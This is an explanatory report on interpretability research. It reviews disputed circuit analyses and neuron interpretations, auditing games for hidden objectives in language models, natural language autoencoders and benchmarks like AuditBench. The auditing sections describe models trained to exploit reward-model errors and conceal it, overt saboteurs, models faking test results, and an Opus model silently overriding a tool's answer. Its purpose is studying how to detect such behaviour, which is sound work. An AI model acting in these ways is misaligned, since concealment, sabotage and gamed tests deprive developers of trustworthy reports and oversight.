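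The researchers trained 100 new copies of this very small network. The coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of them. The new explanation, the best available, guaranteed 50.4% on average, with close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks worked differently from the explanation. In some, for example, the neurons did not share one list of numbers.

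A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, and Wu and colleagues concede that their coset proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal experiments on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and the results still supported the coset explanation. This is more worrying for the field, because most published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification, rest largely on causal experiments.

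A replication test that used either of the first two papers as its answer key would have penalised an agent for reaching the other paper's conclusion. It would also have given no credit for finding the shared list of numbers.

### Evidence that fits several explanations

Closer study reconciled the accounts of the shuffling network. Sometimes it cannot, because several explanations pass every test researchers have agreed to apply. Such a problem is called non-identifiable.

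A small invented network shows how this happens. It has two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and it has to answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- h₃ = a + b
- h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄, and anything above ½ counts as "yes".

| a | b | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Full output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
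| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

One researcher ablates h₃ and h₄, finds that every answer is still right, and reports that the network checks for "a without b" or "b without a". Another ablates h₁ and h₂, also finds no errors, and reports that the network counts the inputs and cancels the count if both are 1. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they share no neurons. The second researcher's circuit would score zero on a replication test based on the first report.

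Agreeing on the circuit would still leave some ambiguity, because nothing in neuron h₄ itself gives a reason to prefer one reading of it over another. h₄ is active only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "a and b" if 1 stands for true. If 0 stands for true, it computes "a or b", because its output is then true unless both inputs are false.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically. They trained networks on simple logical functions like this one, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Researchers can find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Neither approach led to a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. With the second, several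 algorithms passed causal tests of whether the network implements them, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

Tiny networks may exaggerate the problem, since an explanation has few chances to fail when the function has only four possible inputs. Larger networks process more varied inputs, but they also have more components from which to build alternative explanations. Wang and colleagues' analysis includes a mild example, a circuit with half as many heads that was more faithful than the full one.

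Additional tests can sometimes help. In the invented network, faithfulness alone would not settle the two researchers' disagreement, but measuring what every neuron adds to the output, without ablating any, would show that both circuits are running at once. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework in which an explanation should satisfy several complementary criteria.

### The neuron for cats and cars

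The best-known reversal of a human analysis came from one of its original authors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) described neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, as polysemantic because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that reading in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

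The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reports in *推翻一切！* (2026) that, under the new reading, the neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces push its activation in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles.

The original mistake came partly from an automated tool. Feature visualisation is a program that adjusts an image to maximise a neuron's activation. The training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur, and researchers concluded that the neuron detected animals. Cammarata constrained the program to stay close to how real images activate the neuron, and also studied what lowers the activation.

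*Zoom In* had also presented the field's first example of superposition in a real network, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now writes that no later neurons recover the car feature from the dog neurons, and that he never saw a second circuit like it. As Leiphone reports, the "dog" neurons appear to detect any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Later layers use that information to recognise cars as well as dogs.

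Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas almost none had made sense to researchers in the original network. In another experiment, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Each neuron covered a broader version of one thing, rather than the mix of unrelated features that superposition predicts when a network is so short of space. For instance, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

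His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and then comes to detect related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

This idea is difficult to test on a finished network, because a loose enough chain of associations could connect almost any two things. Leiphone describes a neuron whose response could grow from yellow flowers to round objects, then to dogs in a field of flowers, and then to broccoli. The explanation is much more convincing when researchers record the neuron during training and show that it took each step, which Cammarata says he can now do.

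### Does the same hold for language models?

The most quoted estimate in Cammarata's essay is that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023, in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

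He calls the Qwen3-32B audits preliminary and asks readers not to rely on the exact number. The number depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one thing or several. He considered leaving the number out, but early readers wanted at least a rough one.

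Automated tools did much of the work but did not replace human judgement. Agents traced and ablated the connections in the car-and-dog circuit. In the study of language models, a tool flagged neurons that appeared to have unrelated functions, but some of the flags were wrong. A person had to notice that the tool had assigned extra functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it examined only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

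Other researchers were divided over the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the first paper on the shuffling network, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly.

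Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Researchers could know what nine in ten neurons mainly do and still understand little about how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

Potts's objection has had less force since November 2026, when Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest,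 though some were polysemantic.

Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described them. With only a description to go on, a judge model could do three things:

- It predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- It simulated strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

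The first result is the least impressive, because random text contains few near misses. The other two are harder to achieve with a vague description. They are also better evidence than a person's impression that a neuron makes sense, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in most sets of sentences chosen using random directions in BERT.

Outside tests have so far supported parts of the case. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so explaining a single prediction would still involve many neurons. In Goodfire's own model, about 18% of the active neurons remained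 after the cut, because Tigges and colleagues had not cut a block of neurons that every token passes through. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% estimate next.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if judged only by its inputs, but its output is the same for both. The description from Transluce's tool does not mention "John".

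The case for single neurons is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, but the 90% figure still depends on Goodfire's preliminary audits. These results don't rule out superposition in language models, because the experiments used to reject it in InceptionV1 were on image networks. They do show that a human analysis used as an answer key can turn out to be wrong. Before October 2026, a tool that described neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes would have failed a replication test based on *Zoom In*.

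### Checking a paper against its code

Reviewers can find some faults in an analysis without a rival theory, such as code that does not do what the paper describes or results that change on a rerun, but they rarely have time to check. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses MechEvalAgent to do this. Tan also describes its checks on reruns and generalisation. MechEvalAgent needs the code and data as well as the written account so that it can compare them.

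The researchers used it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, some by people and some by AI agents. Its assessments agreed with those of human experts, and it found 51 issues that human reviewers had missed. A missing file and a false conclusion could both count as issues, so the total is better evidence that reviewers miss things than that published findings are wrong.

Testing whether a finding generalises could have helped with the shuffling networks, about half of which do not fit even the latest explanation. Rerunning the code would have helped less, because Stander and colleagues had already reproduced the original set-up exactly and still disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about what the network was doing.

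## Can the tools uncover behaviour that was deliberately hidden in a model?

A circuit analysis explains how a network performs one task, but a developer about to release a language model has a broader worry, that the model may have a goal or habit nobody intended. No published analysis gives a correct answer to check the tools against, and small networks with known circuits are too simple for the question to arise. Researchers therefore have one team train a fault into a full-sized model, and investigators who do not know what the fault is try to find it. The investigators in such an auditing game can be people, AI agents or both, so researchers can compare them.

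### A secret objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues report the results of a game. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose objective was to do whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers by imitating human judgements, and developers use those scores to train the language model.

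The researchers planted the objective in three steps:

1. They trained the model on invented documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. A fictional Oxford study had found, for example, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate and penalise advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors in its answers.
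3. They trained it to keep the objective secret, partly by including prompts designed to extract a confession.

The model also exploited the five errors it had never practised, as well as new ones it read about in news articles in the prompt. This is good evidence that the training produced a general objective rather than just 47 separate habits.

### Four human teams

Four teams then investigated the model. To win, they had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the supposed errors, which was the key step.

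| Team | Access | Found it? | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | No | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1's only active researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active. After looking through almost 200, the researcher found one for errors in reward models. The texts that activated it most included the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts the teams received.

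Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The team wrote a supposed private note that broke off at "I should remember not to mention". Across hundreds of continuations, the model mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found the documents through a fictional name that happened to recur in them.

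Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is weaker evidence for SAEs than it appears, because it is the time of the group's fastest member. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs, but they split it in two after one member in New York solved the game before most colleagues in California were awake.

Marks and colleagues also found that a much simpler tool could have replaced the SAE. Semantic search ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, without using the audited model. With Team 1's sentence as the query, it ranked one of the invented documents 20th. The SAE was better when the researchers had only an example of the odd behaviour, such as an answer that gave an irrelevant atomic number. Semantic search usually failed on these examples, while SAE features for reward-model errors were often still active.

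Access to training data seems to have mattered more than SAEs. Team 4 spent more researcher-hours than the other three teams combined and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. But its members also came from outside Anthropic, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of access, skill and luck.

### Agents play the same game

Unlike people, an AI agent can replay an auditing game repeatedly without remembering the answer, so researchers can add or remove a tool and measure the difference. In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported such tests in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Their investigator agent could talk to the target model from the March game, search its training data and inspect its SAE features.

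A single run won 13% of the time. The agent often fixed on an early idea and stopped considering others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. If runs were independent, just four of them would include at least one winner about as often:

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

Pooling "many" runs therefore succeeded no more often than a perfect judge would when choosing among the answers from four runs. All three human teams with similar access won. The agents' win rates may also overstate their ability, because the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game.

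Bricken and colleagues call interpretability tools and semantic search "key to winning". But agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained on data that did not. Much of the SAE's value may have come from leading agents to incriminating documents, as it had led Team 1.

A later game tested a person and an agent together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent called Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. Its summary reports and average scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read some of the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

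Petri had already flagged most of the incriminating conversations, but it left them out when it summarised them alongside thousands of others, many of which had minor faults. The agent was good at producing evidence but struggled to identify which parts of it mattered.

### Turning an activation into text

SAE features still need interpreting, and in the March game they were most useful for finding suspicious documents. A real fault may have no such documents behind it. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool that writes out what an activation contains, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An SAE compresses an activation into a short list of features, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses it into a few paragraphs of English. It works in four steps:

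1. The target model reads a text, and a program records the residual stream's activation h at one token and one layer.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. This copy contains only the layers up to the one that h came from.
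4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the estimate.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, because the correct vector is known. The verbaliser outputs words, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead. For example, if it writes two explanations of the same activation and the reconstructor's errors are 0.15 and 0.30, training makes explanations like the first more likely because its error is smaller.

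The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The verbaliser needs initial training because a language model has not learned to read an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text before each activation. This step alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Without it, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

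### Why the text may still be false

Suppose a verbaliser wrote "cats" for every activation about dogs and "dogs" for every activation about cats. The reconstructor would learn to swap them back, so the reconstruction could be perfect even though every explanation was wrong.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a false description can still produce a good reconstruction, because the text only needs to contain enough information to identify the activation. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may add inferences that the activation does not contain.

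Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires the explanations to be true, or even readable. To test whether the explanations contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements were a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. The NLAs made such errors at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers found three patterns that help a reader judge a claim:

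- Claims about the general theme were right more often than names, quotations and other details.
- Claims that recurred in the explanations of nearby tokens were more often true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this was unreliable for individual passages.

All of these tests concern claims about the text that the target had read, which anyone can check. They cannot be applied to claims about the target's unstated reasoning, which is mostly what auditors want to know about. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for judging each claim in an explanation separately, since a good overall score can hide a false one.

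The problem may be worse in other models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that false claims increased during standard training in three families of open models. It proposes predicting the whole range of activations that fit an explanation instead of a single one. This kept the gains in information while limiting the growth in errors.

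### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. This is their most convincing case because the explanations led to a specific prediction that they could check.

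In another case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, supported this. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so they are weak evidence that it planned to deceive.

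Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model has recognised that it is being tested. The researchers took explanations of 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any explanation clearly referred to a test. They counted 16% of responses in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, in which Opus never voiced any suspicion, and 26% on problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

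Nobody can directly observe whether Opus has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. The measure rose when they added a direction associated with testing to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted the direction. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same.

The percentages mean little, because sampling more tokens would raise them. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether Opus would resort to blackmail, it detected less awareness of being tested than Opus had expressed in words, and even the explanations of tokens next to those statements did not mention a test.

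### Reading the objective without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reused the March 2025 game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that contained none of the invented documents, and gave both tools to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose Sonnet because it had no knowledge of the paper about the game, which reduces the memorisation problem that Haklay and colleagues found in circuit research.

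Agents without access to the target's training data found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and read in its output that this was a known bias of reward models.

Not needing the documents is a real advance, but the set-up helped in several ways. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The explanations from an NLA placed two-thirds of the way through did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

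The verbaliser also began as a copy of the target, so its weights held traces of the fictional Oxford study. Some of its mentions of the study may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. Such mentions would still help an auditor, but they would be weaker evidence about what the activation contained. The researchers had also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They had good reason to, because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change favours tools like NLAs.

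When the agent could search training data, the NLA's benefit depended on which data the agent had. With only the pretraining texts, the agent found the invented documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. With all the data, the agent mostly searched the later training stages, where it expected to find the cause, and did worse. The NLA helped there.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

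All of these results except those from the sabotage game come from one planted objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess.

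The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
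| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Text completion gives the target model plain text to continue, outside the chat format. Having the model write the user's next message works similarly, because the secrecy training mostly concerned what it says as an assistant.

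Interpretability tools helped on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder secrecy training. The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger secrecy training, which also penalised confessions directly, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

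In some cases, the tools did much better than their average. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI whenever specific laws came up. Without extra tools, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with SAE features and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 by prefilling with a helper model.

Sheshadri and colleagues call the main problem a "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool's output can contain the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. They give three reasons. First, agents often ignored useful tools, and never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, agents were distracted by noisy tools, such as steering towards honesty, which made targets admit to faults they did not have and led agents to pursue these false leads. Third, agents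 failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The gap may narrow with better agents, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. Petri's summary in the sabotage game failed in a similar way. A test that checks only whether a tool's output mentions the hidden behaviour will overstate how useful the tool is to an investigator like Haiku 4.5.

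### Secret words and misleading clues

Some tests hide a single fact, which makes the tool's answer easier to score. In a "taboo" test, researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the tool has to recover the word. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) used this test to evaluate a system of agents that answers questions about a model by following the connections in its attribution graphs, each of which takes an expert hours to read by hand.

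Another of their tasks was to detect spurious features in a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A feature is spurious if it only happened to accompany the right answer in the training data, like the backgrounds in MAIA's dog pictures. On both tasks, Tan and colleagues report that Circuit Oracle matched or beat task-specific methods that do not use the graph. The agents needed no extra training, only a written description of the task and suitable tools. These are narrow questions, though, and the person asking them already knows what kind of fault to look for.

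NLAs can recover secret words too. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from each taboo model's and turned the difference into text. This revealed the secret word for most of the taboo models. The method requires access to both versions of the model, which a developer would normally have.

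### Are planted faults like real ones?

A planted fault provides a definite answer to test a tool against, which published circuit analyses cannot always do. But it may be easier to find than a fault that arises in ordinary training. Narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, according to research that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. In the March 2025 game, even when the prompt was empty, 2.4% of the texts the target model wrote contained information about the supposed errors.

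Planted faults can also be unrealistically hard to find, because the researchers train the model to conceal them. These choices made a large difference in *AuditBench*, where the tools' average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which kind is closer to a real fault in a future model.

Most of these games also don't test whether an auditor can clear a harmless model, which a real auditor must be able to do. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is told to find it. The sabotage game did include two harmless models. The researcher put the chance that each was a saboteur below 50%, but still found signs of trouble that would have needed following up in a real audit.

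Some newer tests use behaviour that nobody planted. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave the language model Qwen clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which Qwen invented a result and did not admit it. NLA explanations of the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the NLA was better.

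The largest test of this kind, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. Agents searched ordinary responses for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, a model made a coding error because some parameter names were misleading. Another agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE did not improve its predictions, although all three tools had helped in auditing games.

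The test may understate what the tools can do, because most of the behaviours were simple and their likely causes were already visible in the conversation. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing the cause, whereas in an auditing game a mention of "reward models" can be enough because the investigator can follow it up.

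## How can progress in interpretability be measured?

Replication tests, compiled programs and planted faults can show whether a tool got a particular answer right, but not how much of a large model remains unexplained or whether researchers know more than they did a year ago. Circuit faithfulness and the head-swapping measure have the same limit because each scores one circuit at a time. Researchers have proposed several broader measures, but these can give very different estimates of how close the same work is to being finished.

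### How much of a network can researchers explain?

The obvious measure of progress is the percentage of a network that researchers have explained, but this depends on whether they count neurons or variance. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. Researchers can describe 900 of them well enough to predict their activations exactly, and each of these has a variance of 1. Nobody understands the other 100, which each have a variance of 21. Researchers have then explained 90% of the neurons but only 900 / (900 + 2,100) = 30% of the variance.

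A third option is to measure what the unexplained part does for the model's predictions:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_partial) / (L_removed − L_full)

Here L_full is the model's normal loss, L_partial is its loss with only the explained part working, and L_removed is its loss with the whole layer disabled. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0. It rises to 3.4 when the 100 unexplained neurons are held at their averages, and to 4.0 when all 1,000 are. The loss recovered is 0.6 / 1.0 = 60%. If the researchers disable the layer by setting its neurons to zero instead, which raises the loss more, L_removed might be 7.0. The loss recovered is then 3.6 / 4.0 = 90%, even though the researchers understand the layer no better than before.

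Some researchers convert a rise in loss into computing power, because a small rise can correspond to a large difference in the computing power used in training. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that the loss of language models fell roughly as C^−0.05, where C is that computing power. At that rate, training a model to a loss of 3.4 takes (3.0/3.4)²⁰ ≈ 8% of the computing power needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

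| Unit | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 90% |
| Variance of activations | 30% |
| Loss recovered, compared with averages | 60% |
| Loss recovered, compared with zeros | 90% |
| Training compute | 8% |

All five figures are correct, and Cammarata's 90% for neurons and Hilton's under 0.01% for the best models could likewise both be roughly right. A percentage is useful only when its unit and baseline are stated, and two percentages are comparable only if they share both.

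Another weakness of loss recovered is that it gives an SAE full credit for an accurate reconstruction even if nobody has described a single feature. An SAE with more features will usually recover more loss, but it also has more features to describe. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2024, on their Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had no gold standard for judging an SAE, so they used its training loss as a proxy. Scoring the descriptions themselves requires putting activations simulated from them back into the model, as Bills and colleagues did for a few neurons in GPT-2 XL.

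### How short is the proof?

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation of a network by what it helps them prove, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later did with the shuffling networks. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, even without knowing how it works, but someone who does know should be able to prove almost as much with far less calculation. The method therefore measures both the length of the proof, in arithmetic operations, and the accuracy that the proof guarantees.

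The researchers tried this on a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 copies, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. The brute-force proof is feasible because there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, but it takes around 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. On the input 10, 50, 52, 20, the 52 gets about 92% of the attention, nearly 12 times as much as the 50, and the 10 and 20 get almost none.

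Gross and colleagues used this structure to shorten the proof. A head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them would alone. They therefore only had to check inputs made up of the largest number, the final number and at most one other. For the example, these include [10, 10, 52, 20] and [50, 50, 52, 20]. If the network is right on all these simplified versions of an input, it must be right on the input itself. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

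Even shorter proofs group all sufficiently small numbers together and analyse parts of the network separately, assuming the worst case for each.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Parts analysed separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, ignoring what the parts share | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

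The last column shows how many values the proof still has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force looks up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The shorter proofs generally left fewer values unexplained, as expected if proof length reflects understanding.

An invented example shows why the guarantee falls. Two parts of a network contribute 5 and −4 to the right answer's lead on some inputs, and −4 and 5 on the rest. The lead is always 1, so the network never makes a mistake. A proof that treats the parts separately has to allow for −4 from both at once, a total of −8, so it can't guarantee anything. Gross and colleagues partly avoided this problem by moving variation that two terms share into one of them before taking the worst case. Their explanation of the network had shown which terms barely vary, and so where this would help. The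 change raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

There is also some evidence that more accurate explanations give better guarantees. One family of proofs assumes that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely, although in the clearest case the relationship accounted for only 41% of the variation.

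*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. The 'guarantee' a proof gives measures the explanation's accuracy, and the proof's length measures its simplicity. The paper is right that few other measures reward both. But a good explanation can get a poor grade because a proof requires certainty. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case errors multiplied to orders of magnitude more than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short account of why small random errors don't build up in this way. If so, the problem will get worse in deeper networks.

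A proof also requires an exact definition of success and of the possible inputs. Success is easy to define when the task is to output the largest number, but nobody has a comparable definition of a good answer to a medical question. The proofs confirmed what the researchers had already worked out but produced no qualitatively new insight into the network.

### Estimating from the weights

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, no longer requires certainty. Its researchers try to estimate what a network will do on average by reasoning from its weights, then compare this with the usual method of running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the comparison.

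Sampling is a strong baseline. With N random inputs, its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 inputs typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, regardless of the network's internal structure. ARC conjectures that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well with the same amount of compute, given an explanation of the network that is not much longer than its list of weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

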